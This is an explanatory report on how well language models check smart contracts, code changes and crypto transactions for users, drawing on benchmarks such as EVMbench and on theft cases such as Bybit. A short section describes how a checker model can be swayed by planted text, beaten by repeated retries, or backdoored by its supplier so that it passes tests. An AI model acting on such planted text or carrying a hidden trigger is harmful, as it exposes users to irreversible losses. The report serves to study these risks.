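# Can language models be trusted to verify code and transactions for their users?

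## What is a user handing over when a model does the checking?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. People increasingly use these models to check things they cannot check themselves, such as whether a program is safe to run, a change to shared software is safe to accept, or a payment is safe to authorise. Here, "the checker" means the model that gives the verdict, together with its instructions and any tools it can call. The person who relies on the checker usually knows far too little about the material to notice a mistake.

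Suppose someone wants to exchange one digital token for another on a website. The website sends a request to their wallet, the application that holds the keys to their funds. The wallet shows a long address, a block of encoded data and a "Confirm" button. The person cannot read the data, so they ask a model, which answers that the transaction is safe, and they press the button. *DeepTx* (2025) describes a system of this kind and includes a sample report in which the model rates the risk as "safe" because two possible warning signs, state changes and the volume of tokens, are typical of legitimate transactions. Wallet makers have begun to support this use of models. MetaMask's documentation for its *Agent Wallet* lists decoding unfamiliar transaction data before signing among the things a user's software agent can do.

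When a user presses the button, their wallet signs a transaction, which is an instruction to the network. In most of the examples that follow, the network is Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep in common. The wallet signs with the user's private key, a secret number that controls the user's funds. Anyone can check the resulting digital signature, but only the key's holder can produce it. A transaction may simply move money, or it may call a smart contract, a program that the network stores and runs and that can hold and move funds of its own. One common call, an approval, lets a contract withdraw tokens from the user's balance later, up to some limit or with no limit. Once the network has recorded a transaction, nobody can normally reverse it.

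Some signatures are not sent to the network when the user makes them. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) explains that these "off-chain" signatures can authorise a login or a future withdrawal without any fee or immediate effect, so the user gets no hint at the time of what they have permitted.

### Why people do not check for themselves

Users mostly can't check transactions themselves. Wallets show accurate information, but in a form meant for machines. Bruikman (2026), writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *Clear Signing*, observes that the last step in many large thefts is a confirmation that the user has no meaningful way to understand. This is usually called blind signing. In Qin and Duan's survey of 50 wallet users, 78% said they looked at the token amount and 71% at the recipient's address, but few examined the fields that set the real scope of the permission. Of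 those surveyed, 64% relied mainly on a familiar wallet or brand, while 32% relied on contract data that they could verify.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 128 experienced users and simulated requests. On an ordinary wallet screen, 36.5% signed an unlimited approval and 32.7% signed a phishing request. No real money was at stake, which may have made participants careless, but they also knew the study was about signing, which may have made them more careful. Experience does not seem to prevent the problem. In *TxSum*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 users, including developers and traders, and found that blind signing was widespread even among experienced users.

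The costliest known example involved people whose job was to approve transfers. On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion from a wallet that needed at least three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack. Attackers had altered the code of Safe{Wallet}, the web interface through which Bybit managed the wallet, so that the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer but signed something else. The signing devices may well have displayed the real request, but as data that people can hardly read. One field, the operation type, showed that the request was not an ordinary transfer. It was 1 instead of 0, which let an outside contract run its code with control over the wallet's storage. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same value a few weeks before, so even an attentive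 signer might have thought it was normal.

Software developers face a milder version of this. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base that others can review before it is merged. Software agents now write many of these, faster than people are willing to read them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews by other agents only. The share that no human read may be lower, since maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Review of some kind is becoming more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of the repositories that accepted such changes in May 2025 merged all of them unreviewed, but by February 2026 only 13% did. Projects also seem more likely to review changes they consider riskier. Those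 that skip reviews did so for 69% of agent-written tests but only 25% of bug fixes.

### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in a post on X on 9 February 2026 that models should do this reading. The idea follows an older ambition of the cypherpunks, programmers who looked to cryptography to protect individuals from institutions: "don't trust, verify everything". According to ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026), Buterin argued that this ambition had been impractical because people will never analyse all the code they depend on, and that language models remove this obstacle. A model on the user's own machine could propose transactions, so the user would not need a third party's website. Another could check the transactions that such websites produce. Models could also audit smart contracts, help interpret formal proofs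 about them, and examine whom an application requires its users to trust.

In 2017 Buterin thought that full self-verification took too much computing power for most users. He withdrew that view in January 2026, according to Digital Money Box's *Vitalik Retracts 2017 “Mountain Man” Take, Citing ZK-SNARKs as Ethereum’s Safety Net*. ZK-SNARKs are short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly, and an ordinary computer can check one easily. But such a proof establishes only that the network followed its rules, not that a contract is well written or a payment wise. The February proposal would use models to check those things.

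A user who runs a small program to check a cryptographic proof does not need to care who made the proof. A user who accepts a model's reading of a contract trusts the model instead of the contract's developers. Calling both "verification" obscures this difference. Relying on the model may well be a good trade, since one model on the user's own side can replace dozens of strangers, but the user is still dependent. They also give up making the judgement themselves, and so lose most of their chance of noticing when it is wrong.

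Buterin was more guarded in a second post, on 22 February, which defined the goal of security as keeping a system's behaviour close to the user's intent. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for Transaction Simulation to Enhance Crypto Wallet Security* (2026) reports that he compared a model to a "shadow" of human common sense, which is useful as one more approximation of what the user wants. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent*, his point was that a model should never be the only judge of intent.

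### Three questions a checker may face

The jobs on Buterin's list are not all the same job, and "is it safe?" can stand for at least three questions.

A user who asks a model whether code is free of dangerous flaws is asking it to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can use to break a security requirement. An example is a path by which a stranger can withdraw other people's deposits. If the model reports a flaw, someone can test the report by trying to exploit the flaw on a copy of the program. A report of no flaws is much harder to test because it covers every way of using the program, including ways that nobody has thought of yet.

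*Does it do what its author says?* To answer this, the checker needs both the code and the author's account of it: the description of a pull request, a website's explanation, or the name of a function. The two differed in the contract used in the Bybit theft. Rivas and colleagues decompiled it and found a function called "transfer", with the same inputs as the standard function for moving tokens. It overwrote the stored address of the wallet's governing program and moved no tokens. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' code. A search for programming mistakes in those few lines would have found nothing of interest, because they worked as the attackers intended.

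To answer *Does this transaction do what I meant?*, a checker has to compare the transaction with an intention in the user's head. EtherWorld relays the example of a user who wants to send Bob one ether, the currency of Ethereum. The wallet has only an address and a network. Reading code, however skillfully, can't establish whether the user copied the address correctly or whether Bob holds its key. A checker can ask the user or infer the intent from context, but its verdict will be only as good as its guess about what the user wanted.

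A favourable answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. An unlimited approval to a well-known exchange may involve sound code and an honest description, yet grant access to far more than the 100 dollars the user meant to spend. A deposit may go to exactly the contract the user intended, even though a thief could later empty it.

### Misses and false alarms

On any of these questions, the checker can be wrong in two ways. A miss (a false negative) is the approval of something harmful or faulty, and a false alarm (a false positive) is the rejection of something harmless. The detection rate is the share of harmful or faulty items that the checker flags, or one minus the miss rate. Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a checker that rejects everything has no misses but also rejects every harmless item.

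Peng and colleagues measured how often users accepted malicious transactions and rejected harmless ones, with and without explanations written by a language model. Ten users saw five malicious and five harmless transactions on an ordinary blockchain website, and ten others saw the same transactions with the explanations added. Without explanations, users rejected 36% of the malicious transactions and 12% of the harmless ones. With explanations, they rejected 88% and 8%. The test measured people's decisions, with only 50 of each type per group, so it is weak evidence of how a model would do alone or on other transactions. It does show that an aid can help users catch more malicious transactions without making them reject more harmless ones.

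How many false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one miss depends on the prices. Let *p* be the share of items that are harmful, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *L* the loss from a miss and *c* the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of errors per item is then

*p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*.

Suppose that one transaction in a thousand is harmful, that a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm $1 in delay, and that the model has the 12% miss rate and 8% false-alarm rate from the test above. Over a thousand transactions, misses cost $1,200 on average and false alarms about $80. If each false alarm instead costs $20, for example because a trade falls through, false alarms become the more expensive error, at about $1,600. In both cases the user sees about 80 false alarms for each harmful transaction, so only about one warning in ninety is real, and people learn to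 click through warnings that are so often false.

When a model misses a problem, the user's loss can vary widely. A team that merges a faulty pull request can often undo the change before anyone exploits it. A blockchain transaction cannot be undone, and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* points out that cryptocurrency lacks the federal insurance that covers American bank deposits up to $250,000. MetaMask offers private coverage of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it has deemed safe.

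Users also notice false alarms immediately and complain about them, while a miss looks exactly like a correct approval until the money is gone or somebody finds the flaw in the code. A company that tunes its checker using customer feedback will therefore hear mostly about false alarms and be tempted to make the checker more lenient.

### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if the user's safety depends on it. This can mislead newcomers, because a trusted component isn't necessarily trustworthy, meaning that it rarely fails. Whether a component is trusted depends on how someone has arranged the system. Bybit's signers trusted the Safe{Wallet} interface in this sense and, without ever having chosen to, the computer of one of its developers. Both failed them when attackers got in through that computer.

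A language model becomes trusted in this sense when a user signs solely on the basis of its check, however accurate it is. The user can be made safer by improving the model or by relying on it less, for example by requiring both a human and a model to approve. Improving the model can work against relying on it less, because people have less reason to double-check a more reliable checker, and its rare misses then do more harm. One participant in Qin and Duan's experiment, which tested a rule-based explainer and not a language model, raised this concern: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation".

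### Who could cause a bad verdict

Sometimes the model makes a mistake that no one planned, such as misreading a long contract or overlooking an interaction between two functions.

Whoever writes the code or transaction may also want a wrong verdict. They choose what the checker reads, so they can disguise the harmful part or add text meant to sway the model. If they can see the checker's answers and try again, they can keep revising until something passes. A third possibility is that the model's supplier or host is at fault. A supplier could train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, and a host could swap the model for another or alter its answers before they reach the user.

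Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, makes much the same distinctions for personal assistants, calling them accidents, jailbreaks and backdoors. A user who runs a model at home no longer has to trust a host, but still has to trust the model's supplier. Buterin notes that almost all "open" models are open only in their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and are not open-source.

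The software around the model belongs in the same group as the host. If Bybit's signers had asked a model to check what the Safe{Wallet} page displayed, it would presumably have approved the routine transfer shown there and been right about it, but the signing device was holding a different transfer.

Each source of failure calls for its own kind of evidence. The miss rate on a sample of ordinary contracts is a fair estimate of plain error on similar contracts. It does not show how much a determined author could get past the checker, because such an author will look for a contract that the checker misses rather than submit a typical one. A model with a backdoor can score perfectly on any test that doesn't include the trigger.

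## How often does a model miss a flaw when nobody is trying to deceive it?

Plain error is the easiest kind of failure to measure, because researchers can give a model programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. The best-known test of this kind for smart contracts is EVMbench, which OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released in February 2026. (The EVM, or Ethereum Virtual Machine, runs Ethereum's contracts.) EVMbench tests agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and work on a task over many steps. The flaws are programmers' mistakes, and nobody planted comments or descriptions to mislead a reviewer.

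### What EVMbench measures

The flaws come from 40 audits, or reviews of a project's code by security specialists. According to *Introducing EVMbench* (OpenAI, 2026), most come from Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws within a fixed period. Others come from the security review of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026) mentions custom tasks built on contracts that were not yet public. All the flaws are severe and could cause people to lose their funds.

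EVMbench gives agents three tasks. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* describes the grading, and Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the size of each task and the best result at launch.

| Task | What the agent must do | What counts as success | Flaws | Best at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
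| Detect | Write an audit report on a whole code base | The report describes a known flaw | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | Rewrite the code to remove a flaw | The attack fails and the project's own tests still pass | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Attack contracts on a private test blockchain | A replay of the agent's transactions drains the funds | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

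The detect task is closest to what a user's checker does. Another language model grades the agent's report by comparing it with the description of each known flaw. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), a match requires the same underlying flaw, in the same part of the code, with the same fix. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested this grader on altered reports. It accepted all 120 that still described the right flaw and wrongly accepted 3 of the 120 that did not, so the grading adds little error. The grader ignores anything the original auditors did not report, so false alarms and new discoveries do not affect an agent's score.

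Published sources give either 117 or 120 as the number of flaws in EVMbench. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* reports that the accompanying paper gave 120, and later evaluators have also used 120. OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws and a best exploit result of 71.0% instead of 72.2%, with no explanation for the differences. The right denominator for the detection scores discussed here is 120.

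The developers concluded from the first results that finding the flaws was the main obstacle. One of their experiments supports this. When they told GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken, it repaired 90.2% of the flaws in the patch task. A user who asks "is this safe?" gives no such hint, which makes the model's task harder.

### How far scores have risen

The lowest miss rate on this test fell from 54% at launch to 19% within a few months. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the detect task with models available at the end of May. GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 flaws (65.8%), Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 (51.7%), Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 (39.2%) and GLM-5.1, a model with downloadable weights, found 36 (30.0%). With access to 83 "skills", which are folders of instructions and checklists for auditing, GPT-5.5 found 97 (80.8%).

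GPT-5.5 was the only model that opened the skills in every audit, and the only one that gained much from them. On the same code, it missed a third of the flaws without the skills in its folder and a fifth with them. When someone just pastes a contract into a chat window and asks for an opinion, a model may well miss more than a third.

A test with newer models gave lower scores. In November 2026, Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* described how the audit firm Dedaub hid its own reports on eight past projects and had agents audit the code again. The reports listed 61 serious flaws, including many of medium severity, which EVMbench leaves out. The six projects written in Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts, contained 22 of the flaws. The median agent found 45% of those 22, up from 23% in June. The best purpose-built agent found 60%, though Dedaub had rerun its heaviest system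 on only four of the six projects. That system cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt to a leading model.

Even with every agent's findings combined, 29 of the 61 flaws across the eight projects went undetected. Most were medium severity, often in a project's business logic or accounting, but they included two of the eight critical flaws.

The agents also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, bringing the known total to 77. The auditors had found 79% of these, and the agents together found 62%. Neither figure is a true detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws both missed. Still, the auditors' misses show that a perfect human reviewer is the wrong standard for judging a model. The audits were done before Dedaub's staff used AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much people and models would find together.

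### Disputes over the benchmark

OpenZeppelin (2026), another audit firm, objected that some of EVMbench's flaws are not flaws. Its researchers reviewed only the more recent audits and rejected four entries, all from Tempo's contracts:

- The benchmark lists a way to drain a pool by calling a withdrawal function again before the first call has finished. Each nested call still reduces the caller's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance would go below zero.
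- A payment voucher for one network can supposedly be reused on another, but the signature covers the network's identity.
- An attacker can supposedly empty a payment channel by forcing a subtraction below zero. The contract's version of Solidity stops any transaction that does this.
- A trader can supposedly cancel one order twice and collect two refunds. The first cancellation erases the owner's address, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without an owner.

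If OpenZeppelin is right, a model that correctly ignored these four got no credit. Dropping them would change GPT-5.5's score from 65.8% to between 64.7% and 68.1%, depending on how many of the four it had "found". That could change the order of closely ranked models, but not the overall results by much. The more serious worry is that the rest of the data, which OpenZeppelin did not review, may also contain errors.

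It chose the recent audits because of a second objection, that models may have read the answers during training. Most of EVMbench comes from public contests in 2024 and 2025. The developers cut off agents' web access during the test, but this doesn't stop a model from recalling reports it read in training. The objection applies at least as strongly to the newer models that now lead. This is a problem for the benchmark because the flaws that models are least likely to have memorised include the ones with disputed labels.

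Peng, Wu and Zhou, of Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, tried to rule out memorisation. They first repeated the original detect task with 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software, the best of which found 47.5% of the flaws. They then tried eight combinations on 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, when all the models they tested were already complete or nearly so. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade, or 65%. If its earlier score had depended mainly on memory, it should have done worse on the new cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score did fall, from 37.5% to 30%. The comparison can't settle how much memory contributed, because the two sets are not equally hard. Each real attack involved a single flaw that a thief had already found worth exploiting.

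The researchers also asked five agents to carry out the attacks themselves, on copies of the blockchain from just before each theft. None of the 110 attempts, which lasted up to six hours each, made a profit. Exploiting a flaw is therefore not necessarily easy once someone has found it. Models can still attack some unfamiliar contracts, however. In an earlier test by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, models built working exploits worth $4.6 million in total for contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended.

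OpenAI and Paradigm seem to have made no detailed public reply. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), which reported BlockSec's results, includes no response from either. OpenAI had conceded some points at launch, including that widely used contracts receive more scrutiny than contest entries and that the grading cannot distinguish a false alarm from a new discovery. The critics also have a commercial interest, since OpenZeppelin and BlockSec both sell security services.

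### Flaws in ordinary software

Models also find serious flaws in widely used programs outside smart contracts. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team ran many agents at once on the software the network depends on. One flaw they found, in a library called libp2p that Ethereum's computers use to exchange messages, let an outsider crash a program remotely. The maintainers have since fixed it. An agent at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found real bugs in popular Python packages by writing tests for them.

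By June 2026, part of the debate had shifted to how exceptional the strongest model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on a range of security tests.

Despite these successes, most of the candidate flaws that agents report are wrong, duplicates or out of scope, according to Baxevanis. The Python project generated about a thousand reports, then used ranking and expert review to select a top group, of which about 86% were valid. *SPECA* describes an agent-based audit of the programs that run Ethereum's network, carried out for a contest. The organisers accepted 17 of its 54 submissions, none of high or medium severity. More than half of the rejected reports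 assumed an attacker or a scope that the contest rules excluded. An improved version of the system found 27.3% of the high-impact flaws in another audit.

Lists of successes like these show that a model can find a flaw that people overlooked for years, but not how many others it missed in the same code.

### False alarms

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, only 29% of GPT-5.5's findings and 20% of Claude Opus 4.8's matched a known flaw. Some of the other findings may have been real, so the share of false alarms may be lower than these figures suggest. In Dedaub's test, about one in ten of each agent's most severe findings was a real, serious flaw that the auditors had missed.

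A second round of checking can remove much of the noise, but it can also discard real flaws. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a filter in the firm's own auditing tool cut its findings on EVMbench from 3,230 to 798, while the detection rate fell from 74% to 67%. The filter discarded about 2,400 findings and, with them, about eight known flaws. An auditor with limited time would probably accept that loss, but a user about to deposit money might not.

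To measure false alarms properly, a test needs code that is known to be safe. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces one, called Deception Benchmark, with 9,695 scored samples in 16 programming languages. About half are vulnerable. The safe ones look dangerous but contain a protection that blocks the attack. The researchers tried 12 models in a single pass, without tools, first with a plain request and then with one that demanded proof of an exploit. Three of the models did as follows:

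| Model | False alarms (plain) | Misses (plain) | False alarms (proof required) | Misses (proof required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |

None of the 12 models kept both its miss rate and its false alarm rate below 10%, whether the request was plain or demanded proof. The low miss rates under the plain request are weak evidence of skill at finding flaws, because most of the models called nearly everything vulnerable. Demanding proof reduced false alarms but made every model miss more flaws.

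The researchers removed samples that models easily judged correctly. The remaining samples are unusually hard, so these rates don't apply to everyday code. An agent with tools might also do better.

### Would the same model say the same thing twice?

There is little direct evidence on how often a model misses a flaw when nobody is trying to deceive it. Peng, Wu and Zhou ran most of their combinations only once, and Mansouri ran each agent only once per round.

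The skills experiment contains something close to a repeated run. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any of the skills, so its two runs differed only in whether it could see their names and descriptions. It found 62 flaws in one run and 64 in the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro also ignored the skills in two of its three set-ups, where its totals went from 34 to 32 and from 32 to 29. So the total seems to shift by two or three flaws out of 120 between such runs. Verdicts on individual flaws may change more often, because a newly found flaw offsets a newly missed one in the total.

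Different teams can get very different results from nominally the same model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on the exploit task at launch, but between 41% and 50% when Peng, Wu and Zhou ran it at various settings. They accessed it through an intermediary service and could not rule out that the service supplied something different. The task has only 24 flaws, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Different checkers also find different flaws, so a user who asks only one model misses some that another would have caught. In Dedaub's Solidity projects, the agents between them found 73% of the serious flaws, while the median agent found 45%.

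### Why finding flaws is not the same as clearing code

At the Ethereum Foundation, a reported flaw counts as a finding only when someone other than its author can run a self-contained demonstration against the real code. Baxevanis warns that even demonstrations can mislead, because some crash only a test version of the program and others start from an internal value that no outsider could produce. But people can check for these mistakes, and after they do, the model's unreliability no longer matters.

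A verdict of "no flaw found" can't be demonstrated in the same way. A function with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible paths, and a contract also stores the results of earlier transactions, so the order of calls matters. The model has followed only some of these paths, and its verdict depends on the assumption that the rest are safe. In Baxevanis's experience, a single agent session does badly on flaws that arise from a series of individually valid steps. Running the same model again helps less than one might hope because, as AWS points out, it samples the same judgement again and does not confirm that the code is safe.

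OpenAI also observed that agents in the detect task sometimes stopped after finding one problem instead of going through all the code. Agents can also mark flawed code as secure. One EVMbench project, Sequence, contained two severe flaws in how it checks signatures, and none of the 26 combinations BlockSec tried found either. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, had examined the mechanism behind one of the flaws and marked it as secure.

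Suppose a program has ten flaws, any of which would let a thief steal all the money it holds, and a model finds nine. For an auditor this is an excellent result, better than any EVMbench score above, and the developers can fix those nine. But a user who deposits savings after the repairs can still lose all of them through the tenth flaw. Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin quoted by Gao and colleagues, says "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit".

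To make the program safe, the model has to find all ten flaws. If it finds each one with probability *d*, independently of the others, it finds all ten with probability *d*¹⁰. At GPT-5.5's best rate of 80.8%, that is about 12%. At 90% it is 35%, and for a 90% chance of finding all ten, *d* would have to be about 99%. Real flaws also differ in difficulty, which lowers the chance further. If models almost never find one of the ten, the chance of finding them all is close to zero, however obvious the others are. In BlockSec's set of 22 attacks, all or nearly all of the agents found six of the flaws, and no agent found four of the others.

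A yes-or-no verdict hides this problem. Even a mediocre checker will reject the original program, because it has to find only one of the ten flaws. If it had a one-half chance of catching each flaw, it would miss all ten about once in a thousand tries. After the repairs, only the tenth flaw is left, and the model has already missed that one, so it will now probably answer "safe". The checker is therefore least reliable on nearly sound programs, which people are most inclined to trust with their money.

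A flaw nobody finds does no harm, and fixing the nine easiest leaves a thief with much more work. That may be enough for a program with little to steal. But contracts often hold large sums in public view for years, and a thief can keep searching with better models than the user had. The median agent in Dedaub's test found about twice as many of the Solidity flaws in the autumn as in June, so some contracts that a model would have passed in June would have failed four months later, though their code had not changed.

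## Can a model tell a user what a transaction will do before they sign it?

Checking a transaction before signing it is easier than auditing a program. An auditor has to consider every way that anyone might use the program, while a transaction is a single call with fixed inputs and takes one path through the code. Ordinary software can do much of the work without a language model by decoding the call, running it on a copy of the blockchain and recording what happens. A model is most likely to help with comparing the outcome to what the user wanted and explaining it, so that the user can decide whether to sign.

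### Decoding a token approval

Suppose a user wants to swap 100 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, on an exchange. The exchange's contract cannot collect the tokens without permission, so its website first sends the user's wallet an approval to sign. The approval contains the address of the USDC contract and 68 bytes of call data, the encoded instructions for that contract. In hexadecimal, the call data starts with 0x095ea7b3, followed by an address padded with zeros to 32 bytes and an amount, here the letter f repeated 64 times.

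Fixed software can decode this exactly. The first four bytes are the function code, taken from a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the text "approve(address,uint256)". The decoder looks up the code in a list, finds that an address and a whole number should follow, and splits the remaining bytes accordingly. The 64 f's are 2²⁵⁶ − 1, the largest number that fits in the field. An approval for that amount lets the spender, whose address is in the first field, take every USDC the user holds now or receives later, until the user cancels the approval. For a limit of 100 USDC, the field would contain 100,000,000, because USDC amounts are recorded in millionths of a token.

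A language model adds nothing to the decoding step, and it might garble a 40-digit address or misplace a decimal point. But fixed decoders also have problems. Anyone can write a contract with a function named "approve" that does something else. Developers sometimes pack data tightly to save fees, and *ERC-8213*, a proposed standard for what wallets should display, points out that ordinary decoders then can't read it. A token's name and number of decimal places also come from outside the call data. In *ERC-7730*, Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) give the example of a worthless token whose contract returns "USDT", the name of a well-known token, when a wallet looks up its name.

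| What the user needs to know | Where the answer comes from | Exact or a judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| The call is to "approve" | Call data | Exact |
| The spender's address | Call data | Exact |
| The amount is the maximum | Call data | Exact |
| The token is the real USDC | A list of known token addresses | Exact, if the list is right |
| The spender is the exchange | Registries, published code, past activity | Judgement |
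| The spender will not misuse the permission | Its code and whoever controls it | Judgement |
| The user wants to give unlimited access | The user | Judgement, unless the user is asked |

A simple rule can detect an unlimited approval every time, but it can't determine whether the approval is a mistake. Legitimate exchanges often request one so that customers don't have to pay for another approval at the next swap. A model given the user's request to swap 100 USDC could flag that the permission is far broader than the task and suggest a limit of 100 USDC.

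### What a simulation can miss

Simulation is also a job for fixed software. A tutorial by the security firm Cyfrin shows how to run an approval on a local copy of Ethereum and compare the call data with what the website displayed. In such a run, the approval above moves no tokens and changes only one number in the USDC contract, the spender's allowance. A preview that lists only the tokens entering and leaving the wallet would show nothing. If the spender is a thief, they take the tokens later, in a transaction the user never sees. A useful simulation therefore has to report changes in permissions as well as balances.

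Wallets usually get the blockchain's current data from an outside company, and if that data is false, the simulation's result will be false too. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes that the wallet check the data with cryptographic proofs and consult several suppliers. This would confirm that the simulation started from the right data, but the data can change before the transaction runs.

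Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a thief who exploited the delay between simulation and signing. A phishing website offered the victim a "claim" of free ether, and the wallet's simulation correctly showed a tiny incoming payment. The thief then changed the contract's stored data. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the same function emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000. No model could have found the theft in the simulation's output, because the simulated transaction was harmless. A model that read the code might have noticed that the contract's owner could change what the function did.

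Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets repeat the simulation just before signing and show how old it is. This shortens the delay between simulation and execution but cannot remove it, because a signed transaction still has to wait for the network to include it in a block. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes a system that simulates the transaction in several predicted versions of the next block, built from transactions already waiting, and warns the user if it fails in too many of them. This helps with ordinary changes, such as a price movement. It is weaker against theft, because a transaction that drains the wallet also counts as a success, and the thief can hold back the crucial change until after the simulation.

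A contract can behave differently in a simulation than in the real transaction, even if its stored data hasn't changed. Its code can read the current block's number and time, and the address that collects the block's fees. If the simulator uses placeholders for these values, the contract can detect them and pay the user in the simulation, then take the user's tokens in the real transaction.

### Who writes the explanation?

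A person can write most of the explanation before any transaction exists. Under ERC-7730, the draft standard by Castillo and colleagues, a contract's developer writes a file that gives each function a plain description, such as "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills in the values from the call data. In an example from *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide on Ethereum's website, the wallet shows that the user will swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH, a token form of ether.

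A working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched the system in May 2026 under the name Clear Signing. Bruikman explains that anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers can vouch for it, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. A further proposal, *ERC-8176*, would let reviewers attach their digital signatures to the file. The user still trusts other people's judgement, but reviewers can examine a description once, without hurry, for everyone who calls the function, whereas a model that explains each transaction as it arrives has to be right every time.

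Castillo and colleagues list several ways to abuse such descriptions. An attacker might get a misleading file into the registry, or name a token "to vitalik.eth" so that a payment to a stranger appears to go to Buterin. Many contracts also let their owners replace the code behind a fixed address. The developer is then supposed to update the description, but until they do, it may describe code that no longer runs.

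The larger limitation is that wallets don't recognise every contract, and when they don't, users sign without knowing what the transaction will do. A model could help most in these cases, since it can read code that nobody has described, but nobody has checked its answer in these cases either. *ERC-8213*'s author was reluctant to rely on models for this reason, though he conceded in the discussion that at present people "just blindly sign".

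### How well do explanations and models work?

No study has measured the whole sequence, from raw request to signature, on a large sample of real transactions, but three cover parts of it.

Qin and Duan's January 2026 experiment also tested whether better explanations change what people sign. Their rule-based decoder described each request and gave it a coloured risk label. Participants saw six requests, either on an ordinary wallet screen or with the decoder's description and label added. The table shows the share who signed.

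| Request | Researchers' risk rating | Ordinary screen | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a collectible token | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited approval | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the explanations, more people signed the two low-risk requests and fewer signed the two dangerous ones. Overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. But almost half of the users refused an ordinary token swap that carried a medium warning, and some complained that they couldn't tell what the medium rating was based on.

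The paper reports 64 people in each group, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and one of its statistical tests is for 103 people. The researchers do not explain the difference. The drop in unlimited approvals, from about 19 people to 5, is still large enough that it may well be real.

In their comments, 48 participants mentioned the risk labels and only 12 mentioned the plain-language summaries. One called the label "the first thing I look at". If people mostly follow the label, a wrong label from a model would probably mislead them even if the explanation beneath it was careful.

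*DeepTx*, published in October 2025, tested using language models to label transactions as safe, suspicious or malicious. The system simulates a transaction, collects the calls, token movements and changes to stored data, and adds the website's code and entries from blacklists. Several models then rate the transaction. If they disagree, each sees the others' answers and reconsiders, for up to three rounds by default. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence then decides the label.

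In a test of only 12 phishing transactions and two harmless ones, each run three times, the system detected 89% of the phishing transactions and raised no false alarms with GPT-4o as the default model. Two harmless transactions provide almost no evidence about false alarms, because a checker that wrongly flagged half of all harmless transactions would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both.

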